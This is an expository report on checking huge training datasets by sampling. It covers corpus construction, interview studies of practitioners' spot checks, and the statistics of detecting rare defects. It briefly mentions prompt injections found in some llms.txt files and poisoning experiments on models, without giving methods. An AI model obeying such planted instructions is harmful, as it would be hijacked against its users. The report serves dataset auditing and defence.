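# Checking large machine learning datasets by sample: what it reveals and what it misses

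## Why large training datasets are checked by sample, and what can be wrong with them

A machine learning model learns from a collection of examples called its training dataset, or corpus. A language model's corpus is mostly documents, such as web pages, books and program code, while a speech model's is recordings, often with transcripts. The people who assemble a corpus have good reason to check what it contains, since spam, wrong labels or private data can affect the model. But a current corpus is far too big for anyone to read or hear in full, so its builders examine a small part and draw conclusions about the whole.

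### How items enter a corpus

Most training text is first collected by a crawler, a program that follows links across the web and saves the pages it reaches. The nonprofit Common Crawl publishes a new crawl most months, and many corpora start from these crawls. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), its crawler collected 2.14 billion pages between 7 and 20 August. At one second per page, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 300 years to glance at them all.

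Raw crawls are messy, so builders clean them with a series of automatic steps. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe in *FineWeb2* how they built a public corpus of about 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages. They started from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, dropped web addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, and extracted the text from each page's code. A small classifier then guessed the language of every document. Next they kept one document from each cluster of near-identical ones. Last, they applied rules of thumb about quality. For instance, a document had to contain at least two of the most common words of its language and could not be too repetitive. Such rules catch gibberish and navigation menus, but they can't detect whether a fluent page is true or exposes somebody's home address.

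Developers filter audio in similar ways. To train its speech model, *MOSS-Speech* (2025) began with about 9 million hours of audio from the internet and used speech-detection software to cut this to roughly 4 million.

Many corpora also need labels, such as a transcript for a recording or the name of a language for a document. People sometimes do this work. For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset creators, some of whom had hired crowd workers or students to generate data. In the biggest corpora, software usually has to do the labeling, or the builders take a shortcut. *YODAS v3* (Chen, Takamichi and colleagues, 2026) presents 1.1 million hours of speech from YouTube in 147 languages. Chen and colleagues used the locale YouTube supplies with each video as the language label, because running a language detector on everything would have cost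 too much. By that label, Welsh and Arabic have the most speech, with roughly 25,000 hours each, while English makes up less than 2% of the corpus. Chen and colleagues attribute this distribution to their method of searching for videos language by language. But Welsh has fewer than a million speakers, so wrong labels could also explain it. Checking this would require listening to some of the recordings labeled Welsh.

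Finally, some items have no human author. The 10.6-trillion-token corpus in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) includes synthetic questions and answers about code, code reviews, and translations between programming languages. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models process text.) The MOSS-Speech training data combines recordings with speech that a voice synthesiser produced from written text.

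### How long it would take to read or hear everything

The Slovak part of FineWeb2 gives a sense of the scale, because it is neither one of the giants nor one of the tiny corpora. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, count 26,470,482 documents in it, with an average length of 438 words. Adults read English silently at about 240 words a minute. At that rate:

- 26,470,482 documents × 438 words ≈ 11.6 billion words
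- 11.6 billion words ÷ 240 words a minute ≈ 48.3 million minutes, or about 805,000 hours
- 805,000 hours ÷ 2,000 hours a year ≈ 400 working years

This is probably an underestimate. It leaves no time for deciding whether anything is wrong with a document, or for writing the decision down.

Four hundred readers could in principle finish the Slovak documents in FineWeb2 in a year, but Slovak accounts for only about half a percent of the dataset's documents. New crawls also keep arriving, and a reviewer who later thinks of another defect to look for has to start again. Developers also train on more than one corpus. The language model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) was trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, only some of them from FineWeb2. Reading them all would take more than 140,000 working years, even at two tokens per word.

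The calculation is simpler for audio because listening takes as long as the recording. The 1.1 million hours of YODAS v3 would take 550 working years to hear. Chen and colleagues call it the largest open speech dataset, which is true of datasets whose audio anyone can download. The collection in *OLMoASR* (2025) is larger, at 3 million hours or 1,500 working years, but its builders released identifiers for the recordings rather than the audio itself. Companies have much larger private datasets. The electronics firm Xiaomi reports in *MiMo-Audio* (2025) that it trained a model on more than 100 million hours of audio, or over 50,000 working years.

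Orr and Crawford found that creators of large datasets could not view every picture or read every article in their own collections.

### The vocabulary of checking

An item is one unit of a corpus: a document, an image, an audio clip, a training task. A defect is any property of an item that the reviewer wants to find, and its prevalence is the share of items that have it. In a sampled audit, people judge a sample of items and draw a conclusion about the corpus. How much that conclusion is worth depends heavily on how they chose the sample:

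- In a random sample, every item has the same known chance of selection.
- A convenience sample consists of whatever is easy to reach, such as the first rows of a file.
- For a stratified sample, the reviewer draws separately from each of several groups, such as languages or websites.
- For a targeted sample, the reviewer draws from items that some signal marks as suspicious, such as a high count of swear words.

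The alternative to a sample is a full scan, an automated check of every item. A scan can flag items that have no defect and miss defective ones, and each kind of mistake has its own measure. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a corpus of one million contain a private phone number, a prevalence of 0.1%. A program flags 800 documents, and 600 of those contain a number. Its precision, the share of flagged items that have the defect, is 75%. Its recall, the share of defective items that it flags, is 60%.

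A reviewer who looks at a defective item may not recognise the defect, and the chance that they do is called reviewer sensitivity. For example, a tired reader skimming a long page may well miss a phone number near the bottom.

Even if a reader judges every item in a random sample correctly, the sample gives only an estimate of the prevalence, because another sample would contain different items. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of cases, usually 95%. If 8 documents in a random sample of 100 are spam, a standard method gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 15% for the share of spam in the whole dataset.

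Developers also often use "sampling" to mean drawing part of a dataset to train on, rather than to inspect. *UltraX* (2026) took 20 billion tokens at random from each of four web corpora and trained models on them. Nobody needs to read a sample of this kind, and reading 20 billion tokens would take one person about 350 working years, assuming two tokens per word. Random selection doesn't clean the data either, so a defect that is common in the original dataset will be about as common in the training set.

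Training data can also repeat some documents deliberately. Penedo and colleagues repeat documents up to ten times, giving the most weight to those whose duplicate counts are associated with low rejection rates in their quality filters. If a document appears ten times in training, so does any defect in it. A random sample of the distinct documents will therefore represent the corpus fairly but give a skewed picture of what the model is trained on.

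### Five kinds of problem

Faults in a dataset differ in how common they are, where they occur, and whether a person could see them at all. Five kinds are distinguished here because they require different checks.

Some defects are common throughout a dataset. In YODAS v3, human-made subtitles cover only 3.7% of the data and YouTube's software produced the rest, so anyone who opens a few random items will find a machine transcript almost at once. Whether this counts as a defect depends on the purpose. It matters a lot to someone who wants transcripts that a person has checked, but it may matter less for training. Chen and colleagues trained speech recognisers after discarding either no clips or the 10%, 20% or 30% with the lowest transcript-matching scores, and in six languages out of seven the model did best when they discarded none.

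Other defects are just as scattered but very rare. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 files called llms.txt, which website owners publish for language models to read, from its July 2026 crawl. A few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack an AI system that reads the text. If "a few" means ten, the prevalence is below two in 100,000. If those ten are on unrelated websites, finding one doesn't help a reviewer find the next. A short formula gives the number of items a reviewer would have to read to have a good chance of finding even one.

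A defect can also be rare in the whole corpus but affect most of one part of it. FineWeb2 had this problem with small languages closely related to a major one. Suppose the language classifier wrongly assigns one in a thousand of a major language's 100 million documents to a small related language that has 10,000 genuine documents. The small language's corpus now holds 110,000 documents, of which 91% are in the wrong language. The same 100,000 errors would be only 0.002% of all 5 billion documents in FineWeb2. The example is invented, but the proportions are realistic. Penedo and colleagues report that text from a related language sometimes made up more than 90% of a small language's data, and they added a final filter to remove it. Defects can also be concentrated in a few websites. Šuppa and colleagues traced 5.32% of the Slovak documents to a machine-generated content farm on two hosting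 domains.

Other problems can be found only by comparing items. After a conference had accepted the YODAS v3 paper, Chen and colleagues found and removed duplicate videos in the corpus, which reduced the total from 1.4 million hours to 1.1 million. A duplicate video may have nothing else wrong with it, so a listener checking a sample would notice the problem only if the sample included both copies and they remembered the first when they reached the second.

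Imbalance is another problem that a reviewer can find only by counting, because no single example shows it. One creator told Orr and Crawford that a dataset of people assembling furniture had too many men because the team didn't have the time or money to discard recordings to balance it. *Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) examined nine audio datasets and found that they were often biased against women.

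Gaps are even harder to find, because missing items can't appear in a sample. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 1,320 of them more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Each of those pages may be flawless, so to notice that news, letters and everyday talk are scarce, a reviewer needs some idea of what writing in that language should include.

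The fifth kind is present in individual items, but a person who inspects them cannot see it. An audio file's sampling rate, the number of measurements per second, limits how high a pitch the file can hold, but a high rate doesn't guarantee that high pitches are there. Speech recorded through a cheap laptop microphone can be saved at 48,000 measurements a second, much as a small photograph can be enlarged without adding any detail. The audio format of YODAS v3 adds to the problem because it plays back at 48,000 measurements a second whatever the quality of the original. A reviewer will find the expected rate in the file's description and may hear clear speech. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the highest frequency present in each recording, using five random one-minute stretches if the recording ran longer than five minutes. They found that 92.5% of the data in YODAS v3 had a real quality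 equivalent to more than 32,000 measurements a second. Older datasets did worse. An earlier analysis that they cite found a mismatch between stated and real quality in about a quarter of the recordings in LibriTTS, a popular collection of read English speech, and in practically all of those in Common Voice, a collection in more than 100 languages.

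## What practitioners say about how they choose what to look at

Research on how practitioners choose which items to inspect relies mostly on interviews. The interviews published between 2023 and 2026 agree on the main points. Practitioners look at a few items that are easy to access, inspect more when a model doesn't work as expected, and trust much of the rest without checking it.

### Top rows and spot checks

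The most direct account is *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (Qian, Reif and Kahng, 2024), which reports half-hour interviews at Google with ten people who worked with text datasets for language models. Four built tools, three developed models and three evaluated them. All ten said they judged data by opening it in a spreadsheet and looking at a handful of examples. One evaluator said, "I'll read the first 10 examples, and then maybe some in the middle." A model developer relied on intuition and on "individually spot checking examples".

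The first ten rows are a convenience sample, and if the file is sorted by source, all ten may come from the same website. A spot check could be better or worse, depending on how the reader chooses the rows. Qian and colleagues don't quote anyone who drew rows at random, although this can be done with a single spreadsheet formula.

Seven of the participants also wrote their own code to explore data. Code can check every row, but only for what its author thought to look for. Reading is partly limited in the same way. Because the participants were free to look at anything, Qian and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits one's expectations. One participant described looking over the data to see "that things make sense", which is not quite the same as looking for problems.

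The participants told the interviewers that the spreadsheet habit was their own behaviour rather than best practice, and they supposed that other practitioners had more sophisticated tools. Within this group, at least, they were wrong, since all ten had the same habit.

Audio is harder to check than text because nobody can skim a recording. Reid and Williams (2023), in *Right the Docs*, interviewed 13 people in seven countries who worked with voice data or something close to it. One, who used free datasets because commercial ones cost tens of thousands of dollars, asked how anyone could listen to 100,000 hours of audio, which would take 50 working years, and concluded, "You can randomly sample and hope for the best that you catch something." This person would have preferred exact records of how and where each recording was made.

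Even casual inspection reveals problems. In *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) report advice from 18 dataset creators they had interviewed, several of whom recommended looking through the data by hand. A creator of WorldStrat, a collection of satellite images, did this and noticed black bars across some pictures, caused by a mismatch between two coordinate systems in the files' descriptions. A colleague on the project said that looking through the data manually had been a "massive debugger several times". One of the voice practitioners who spoke to Reid and Williams had worked with a popular speech dataset for a while and thought they knew it, but they only realised that all the speakers were North American when they started listening. The paper describing the dataset had said so explicitly.

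These are good arguments for looking at some data rather than none, but they don't show that a handful of items is enough. Almost any ten clips will reveal that a dataset has only North American voices, and the black bars, which came from a systematic error, were probably common too. Neither case shows how well a casual look would catch a defect that affects one item in 100,000.

### Suspicious items and expert-checked sets

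Model developers at Google told Qian and colleagues that they didn't look at training data unless the model's outputs surprised them. One said they assumed the data team had already fixed everything. If the trained model "doesn't look right", they examine the data and send their complaints back.

This saves a lot of reading, but it works only for defects that cause visible trouble. A model trained on a corpus that contains private phone numbers might answer thousands of test questions well without ever producing one, so nobody would have a reason to look at the data. Surprise also gives little guidance about which items to read, because a developer who knows that something is wrong with the model still has to guess which documents are responsible.

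An engineer on an automotive project described a more precise method in an interview for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026). The paper draws on interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with 16 practitioners from nine organisations, conducted between April and June 2026. Annotators on the engineer's team mark road lanes in lidar data, the clouds of points that a laser scanner produces as a car drives along. A script catches simple mistakes in the annotations, but it can't detect whether a lane marking is in the wrong place. A person could, but there is "no way to check every one of them".

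The team therefore trains a first model on the annotations as they are, mistakes included, and runs it over the whole dataset. For each sequence, the team computes the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the annotation. The sequences with unusually high loss form a targeted sample, whose annotations the team suspects are wrong and reworks before training again. Gopinath and colleagues point out that this method can miss consistent mistakes, because the model learned from the same kind of annotations. If annotators consistently put a certain marking in the wrong place, the model will probably learn to put it there too, and the loss will be low.

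Another approach is to make a small set of items that people have checked carefully. *The Evolution of LLM Adoption in Industry Data Curation Practices* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the Google interviews at the same company, describes "golden" datasets, which subject experts create, and "super-golden" ones, which a more varied group of experts validates more strictly. An expert has attended to every item in such a set, so nobody has to choose which of its items to look at. But developers typically use golden data as a standard for judging a model's outputs, so even a flawless golden set doesn't show that the training data is good.

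The follow-up also included a survey of 84 people and a user study in which 12 practitioners tried tools built on language models. The survey questions were about the use of language models at work, not about how people check data, so it gives no figures on how common each habit is.

### What people rely on instead of looking

Orr and Crawford held their interviews between July and September 2022, mostly with the creators of widely cited datasets. One had helped make C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl's web pages that Google researchers built to train the language model T5. This person said at some point a dataset becomes "too large to audit", especially by hand. Orr and Crawford report that creators rarely looked at the data they pulled into training sets, and describe several substitutes for looking.

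To remove pornography, the C4 team filtered pages automatically using a public list of obscene words. They left the list unchanged because editing it would have meant "putting our own beliefs" into the dataset. A member of the team later called the filter "very poor and boneheaded" for its purpose. It removed a disproportionate amount of health information for LGBTQ people and of text in minority dialects of English.

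A reviewer would have had to sample the rejected pages as well as the finished corpus to find this gap. Sometimes the missing data does not exist, so no sample can include it. A product owner who analyses vehicle crashes told Gopinath and colleagues that the most severe impacts destroy the hardware that records them. The product owner's team could study 10,000 crashes and believe it understood crashes, yet lack the 10% that the product owner estimated account for 95% of fatal accidents.

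Academic reputation was a second substitute for checking the data. A creator of TweetEval, a test collection assembled from existing datasets of tweets, admitted that "we didn't even check for these kinds of biases" because most of the datasets had already appeared in publications. Another creator, of the language benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE, regarded heavily cited datasets as "implicitly community vetted". Orr and Crawford reply that a citation count shows how well known a dataset is, not how good it is. If each new user relies on earlier ones to have checked the data, a dataset could collect thousands of citations without anyone having examined it closely.

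Peer review may make documentation worse. One creator told Orr and Crawford that researchers who are frank about a dataset's limitations get more rejections, because reviewers copy the listed limitations into their reports. Documentation often lacks details that a careful listener would want. Reid and Williams went through the websites, papers and description files of nine voice datasets. Eight gave some information about the speakers' gender, but only two covered accent and only one covered age. None included a statement of the dataset's biases or limitations.

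Some dataset creators suggested to Orr and Crawford that a big enough dataset would outweigh its low-quality items, and some thought it would dilute harmful content as well. This is doubtful. If one page in a thousand in a crawl is harmful, adding more pages from the same sort of crawl increases the number of harmful pages and leaves the proportion the same. The added pages would have to be cleaner to lower it.

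Finally, practitioners rely on each other, like the Google model developer who assumed that the data team had fixed everything. Another participant in that study, who worked on data-processing infrastructure, said that different teams contribute parts of a training dataset and "nobody really reviews it because you can't". The creator of C4 recalled that nine people had worked on T5 and "none of us was the dataset person". Gopinath and colleagues heard much the same four years later. Teams could explain their own source, model or check, but nobody was responsible for the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

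### Why they work this way

Practitioners most often cite a shortage of time and people. Every creator in the 2022 interviews mentioned limited resources such as time, money or computing power. Conference deadlines and the fear that a rival group might publish first added to the pressure. At Common Crawl, only one engineer was technically able to collect and curate the data for release, and he said he had to choose tasks he could finish quickly. He also preferred to improve the next crawl rather than clean up the old ones. That is reasonable given his workload, but developers still train models on the old crawls.

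Careful human work is also slow. One voice practitioner told Reid and Williams about a project in which a team listened to 12,000 recordings and transcribed every word. The recordings came to 20 hours of speech, one five-thousandth of the 100,000 hours that another participant despaired of hearing.

Participants at Google told Qian and colleagues that spreadsheets were quick, flexible and easy to learn. They were also easy to share, which matters because directors and lawyers have to review some sensitive datasets and may not be able to run code. A team might choose a spreadsheet over a specialised tool that finds more problems if many of the people involved couldn't open the tool.

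The participants disagreed about why nothing better had replaced spreadsheets. Those who built tools thought the field was too new and changing too fast. Model developers and evaluators thought their needs were too particular for any general tool. But when the interviewers asked what those needs were, the answers overlapped. Six people wanted a summary of a dataset's main features that would point them to the relevant items, four wanted safety checks, and three wanted to see how long the texts were. The toolmakers seem more likely to be right, though it's hard to be sure with ten participants.

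Practitioners also disagree about what they are looking for. Every participant in the Google study named data quality as a challenge, but one called it "subjective" and said that many people disagree about which data is good. Another said that people can't agree on the criteria for safety data, let alone apply them at scale. Even with a perfect sample, if one reviewer counts an advertisement as spam and another counts it as ordinary web text, they can read the same thousand documents and report very different rates of spam.

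The disagreement arises partly because people use data for different purposes. An engineer in the 2026 interviews said that when a model produces the training labels, most of them only need to be good enough. Another participant applied different standards to training data and test data. For *Emerging Data Practices*, Alvarado Garcia, Candello and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 practitioners who handled data at three stages of developing language models. They too report that data practices, and what people rely on, change from stage to stage.

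For some participants, quality includes whether they may legally use an item. One person who worked on language models told Gopinath and colleagues that their organisation accepted only data with a permissive licence or an explicit contract, and then spoke of "the impossibility of knowing what is legal data". Reading more items would not help much, because an article looks the same whether or not its publisher has agreed to its use.

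### What laws and standards ask for

Regulation offers practitioners little guidance on how much data to read. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, but it sets no sample size for checking it.

China's guidance is more specific. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) took effect on 1 November 2025 as a recommended national standard. Under it, a provider checks a random sample from each data source before collecting anything, and checks the data again after collecting it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider must not use the source. People must also check a sample from each batch of annotated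 training data. Annotators must redo the batch if the sample contains an inaccuracy, and the provider must discard it if the sample contains illegal content. A reviewer must approve every annotation meant to make a model safer.

The rules for checking sources don't specify how many items to check, but Tech Jack Solutions, in a guide to the Chinese requirements, gives a figure of 4,000 sampled items for the manual check when a provider files a service with the regulator. This is manageable, since one person would need about 120 hours, or three working weeks, to read 4,000 documents as long as the average Slovak document in FineWeb2.

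The protection the 5% limit gives depends on what counts as a source. Under the standard, a source can be a single domain name or an entire open-source dataset. A developer who downloads a web corpus could treat it as one source and draw one sample, in which a website full of bad content would hardly show. Treating every domain as a source would catch that website, but might require millions of samples. The standard does allow keyword searches and classifiers in place of human readers, and it separately requires providers to filter all of their training data.

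### How far to trust the interviews

All of these groups are small, and the researchers chose participants for their experience or found them through professional contacts. Many of the people they approached said no. Orr and Crawford contacted 47 dataset creators and interviewed 18, while Reid and Williams approached 32 people and interviewed 13. Those who agreed may have been unusually careful about data, or unusually willing to admit to not being careful. The "all ten" result at Google is therefore not a reliable estimate for the industry.

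The biggest gap in this literature is private laboratories. Of the 18 creators, 12 were at universities when they made their datasets, four were at nonprofits and only two were at private companies. Staff at private companies were generally reluctant to talk. The interviews with Google's practitioners are an important exception, but they cover only ten people at one firm, and the follow-up by Qian and colleagues reports the same ten interviews. The newest study is skewed towards vehicles and other safety-critical systems, which nine of its 16 participants work on. There is very little in this literature about how the leading developers of language models select items for inspection in 2026.

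People also don't always do what they say they do. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), an interview study of data quality under European regulation, acknowledges that interviews capture perceptions, and recommends observing organisations at work as well. The accounts here probably don't exaggerate how carefully people check, since anyone trying to impress an interviewer would be unlikely to admit to reading the first ten rows. But people could easily forget checks they make without thinking, or leave out checks that other teams make for them.

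The interviews also don't measure how often a spot check misses a defect, because practitioners can report only the defects they noticed. To measure this, someone would have to plant known defects in a dataset, or recheck it with a more thorough method, and count how many the first reader had found.

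## What probability theory says about finding rare defects

The prevalence of a defect and the size of a random sample determine how often the sample would miss the defect, at least if the reviewer recognises every bad item they see. Nobody has to plant defects in the dataset to work this out.

Suppose a corpus of one billion documents, about a fifth the size of FineWeb2, contains 1,000 bad ones, such as prompt injections or pages with somebody's medical records. The prevalence is one in a million.

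### The chance of finding at least one

It is easiest to start with the chance of finding nothing. If the prevalence is p, one random document is good with probability 1 − p. Two random documents are both good with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n of them are all good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case the sample contains at least one bad document, so:

- chance of at least one bad document = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

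With p at one in a million, a sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including at least one of the 1,000 bad documents. Reading 10,000 documents as long as the average Slovak page in FineWeb2 would take about 300 hours.

A sample of n documents has a 95% chance of including at least one bad document when the probability of a miss, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 0.05. Solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. For the 1,000 bad documents, that means a sample of about 3 million, or 46 years of full-time reading.

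| Prevalence | Chance with 100 items | Chance with 1,000 | Chance with 10,000 | Items for a 95% chance | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | >99.9% | >99.9% | 299 | 9 hours |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | >99.9% | 2,995 | 91 hours |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 29,956 | 910 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 299,572 | 4.6 working years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2,995,731 | 46 working years |

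The same percentages recur along the diagonals because, for rare defects, the chance depends almost entirely on n × p, the average number of bad items in a sample. If a defect affects one item in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 items has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. The average is still one because some samples contain two or three.

The table applies only to random samples, so someone who reads the first 10,000 rows of a file can't use it.

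### What a clean sample rules out

More often, reviewers have read n items without finding a defect and want to know how common it could still be. The usual answer is the rule of three, under which they can be 95% confident that the prevalence is at most about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand argued for the rule in a 1983 medical article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

Eypasch (1995) sets out the derivation for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. The more common an event is, the less likely a run of n cases without it. To find the prevalence p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance, we again solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, this time for p. The solution is close to 3/n, even for small samples. With 20 cases, the approximation gives 15%, against an exact figure of 14%.

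Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations that reported no patient losing a limb or dying from an injury to a major blood vessel. The highest risk compatible with the data ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

The practitioners at Google who judged a dataset by its first ten examples would have learned little about rare defects even if they had picked the ten at random, because ten clean items are compatible with a defect rate of up to 26%. One guide describes a check of 4,000 items for Chinese providers. If all 4,000 are clean, the limit falls to 0.075%, but a corpus of a billion documents could still contain up to 750,000 bad ones.

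As with any confidence interval, the 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit over repeated samples. It is not the probability that a particular corpus has a defect rate below the limit, which also depends on how likely the defect seemed before sampling.

*Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) gives a formula for combining a prior probability with the result of a sample. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that the billion documents contain 1,000 bad ones or none. A clean sample of 10,000 raises the probability of "none" from 50% to only 50.25%, while a clean sample of 3 million raises it to 95%. The smaller sample provides almost no evidence because it would probably be clean even if the 1,000 bad documents were there.

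The same problem arises in cancer research. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* (2026) examines RNA features that might serve as markers of liver cancer because they weren't found in samples of normal tissue. When it applied the 3/n limit, the number of candidates whose absence from normal tissue had real support fell from 981 to 8.

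*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that prior knowledge can make a clean sample more informative. In its example, a dye that radiologists had long used caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, while a new dye had caused none in 167. By the rule of three, the new dye's risk could be as high as 1.8%, 12 times that of the old one. Winkler and colleagues instead began with the belief that the new dye was about as risky as the old, with a 95% chance that it was less than five times as risky. After the 167 patients, their 95% upper limit on its risk was 0.11%.

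Someone who has audited five earlier crawls could apply the same method to the sixth. But much of the improvement comes from the starting belief, since 167 patients provide little information about a risk of 15 in 10,000. If the sixth crawl reached a new part of the web, that belief could be badly wrong.

### Setting the rate in advance

To plan a sample with the detection formula, a reviewer needs a value for p, which they don't know. Green calls this a circular argument in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*. Vets who have to show that a herd or a country is free of an infection avoid the circularity by choosing a threshold called the design prevalence, the lowest prevalence that the survey should be able to detect. It need not resemble the true prevalence. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), who reviewed the methods behind such surveys,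 report that the designers should also decide beforehand what counts as a case, which animals the survey covers and over what period.

Manufacturers had worked with agreed thresholds for decades before that. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Laboratories developed their tables for acceptance sampling in the early 1930s and published them in 1940, according to Vandenbemden (2024). An inspector tests a random sample from each batch of goods, and the buyer accepts or rejects the batch based on the result. The US military used the method for bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship, according to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* Financial auditors use a version called discovery sampling for errors that should be very rare. HUD OIG (2011), the inspector general's office at the US housing department, tells its auditors to choose a confidence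 level of at least 90% and a tolerable error rate of 5% to 10%, and to accept no errors in the sample. At 90% confidence and a 5% rate, 45 items are enough. People who review datasets often have no agreed rate, no shared definition of a defect, and no rule about what happens if they find one. China's standard does set a limit of 5%, which is 50 million documents in a dataset of a billion.

### A fixed rate and a fixed number

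The detection formula does not include the size of the corpus. If 1% of documents are spam, each random draw has a 1% chance of being spam, whether the corpus holds a million documents or a trillion. USDA APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables* gives an example from animal health. To detect an infection that affects 10% of a herd, using a test that catches 86% of infected animals, a vet needs to test 33 animals in both a herd of 1,000 and a herd of 100,000.

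The result is very different if the vet wants to detect a fixed number of infected animals. For ten infected animals and the same test, the agency's sample sizes are 59 animals in a herd of 200 and 300 in a herd of 1,000, about 30% of the herd in each case.

If a reviewer reads a random sample of n of the N items in a corpus, the probability of missing any particular bad item is 1 − n/N. If there are d bad items, the probability of missing all of them is about (1 − n/N)ᵈ. For a given d, this probability depends on the share of the corpus that the reviewer reads.

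| Bad documents in the corpus | Share to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Documents to read in a corpus of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950 million |
| 10 | 26% | 259 million |
| 100 | 3% | 29.5 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |

If a corpus of ten million documents contains 1,000 bad ones, a reviewer would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the same number of bad documents were in a corpus the size of FineWeb2, which has 5 billion documents, the reviewer would need to read about 15 million. Adding clean documents to a corpus therefore makes the bad ones harder to find.

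For many defects, the rate matters most. Spam wastes training time roughly in proportion to its share of the corpus, so a reviewer can ignore it at a rate of one in a million. For other defects, the absolute number matters more. Each leaked medical record harms the patient it describes, however large the corpus is, and the same is true of illegal images like those researchers found in LAION-5B, a collection of links to billions of pictures. The number can also matter for deliberate sabotage. In some poisoning experiments, a similar number of planted documents was enough to change models trained on corpora of very different sizes.

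Ausvet's *Sample size to achieve specified population level sensitivity*, an online survey-planning calculator for vets, reflects this distinction. The user may leave out the population size if the target is a proportion but must enter it if the target is a number of animals. A dataset reviewer who says "300 items should be enough" has therefore assumed a target rate of about 1%, perhaps without realising it.

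### Detecting, estimating and removing

Estimating how common a defect is takes a much larger sample than finding one example of it. In *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, Stevenson (2021) calculates how many cattle a vet should test to estimate the prevalence of brucellosis, a bacterial disease, if about 15% of the animals are thought to have been exposed. To be 95% confident that the estimate is within a fifth of the true value, meaning between 12% and 18%, the vet needs to test 545 animals. Detecting the disease at that prevalence, with the same perfect test, would take only 19.

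For a margin of error equal to a fraction r of the prevalence, the formula is:

- n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (r² × p)

The figure 1.96 is the number of standard errors on each side of an estimate that gives 95% confidence. When r is one fifth and p is very small, n is about 96/p, or 32 times the sample needed for detection. The reviewer has to keep reading until they have found about 96 bad items, because a count of 96 varies randomly by roughly 20% either way. In the corpus of a billion documents, they would have to read 96 million documents, which would take more than 1,400 working years.

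A single find is a poor basis for estimating prevalence. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a European report on animal disease, warns that one positive test doesn't show that the prevalence is above the threshold the survey was designed for. Suppose one document in a million is bad, and many reviewers each check a random sample of 10,000. About 1% of them will find a bad document. Nearly all of those reviewers will find exactly one and estimate the prevalence at one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high. The other 99% will find none and estimate it at zero.

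Removing a defect is harder than detecting it, because reviewers can delete only the bad documents they find. The 3 million documents that give a 95% chance of detection contain three bad ones on average, and deleting those leaves about 997. To remove 95% of the bad documents by reading, a reviewer would have to read 95% of the corpus, which would take more than 14,000 working years.

The three examples found can still help locate the rest. If they share an unusual phrase, a program can search all billion documents for it. The search will catch more of the other 997 if they closely resemble the first three, but the sampling formulas can't predict how closely they do.

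### When reviewers make mistakes

Real reviewers overlook things. If a reviewer recognises a bad document with probability s, the reviewer sensitivity, then each random document leads to a find with probability s × p instead of p. Sergeant gives the resulting chance of at least one find:

- 1 − (1 − s × p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of the documents are bad and a reviewer recognizes only a fraction s of the bad ones they read, the sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one grows from about 3/p to about 3/(s × p). When 1,000 documents in a billion are bad, a reviewer who catches 80% of the bad documents they read would need to read 3.75 million documents to find one, and a reviewer who catches half would need to read 6 million. The rule of three changes in the same way. If the reviewer finds nothing bad in a sample of n documents, the 95% upper limit on the fraction that are bad is about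 3/(s × n) instead of 3/n.

A careful reviewer's occasional misses only slightly lower the chance of finding a defect. Stevenson and Sergeant, in *Surveillance System Assessment using epiR*, calculate that testing 300 samples with 95% sensitivity has a 94.3% chance of detecting a disease with 1% prevalence, compared with 95.1% for a perfect test. But for some defects, sensitivity is close to zero. For example, someone listening to clear speech with a high stated sampling rate may be unable to tell that the highest frequencies are missing, in which case no sample is large enough to reveal the defect.

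Usually nobody knows s precisely. Green's calculator lets users enter a range of plausible values for a test's sensitivity, which will probably increase the required sample size. To measure s for a dataset review, a team could mix known bad documents into the review sample and count how many the reviewers catch. The result would hold only for defects like the ones the team planted.

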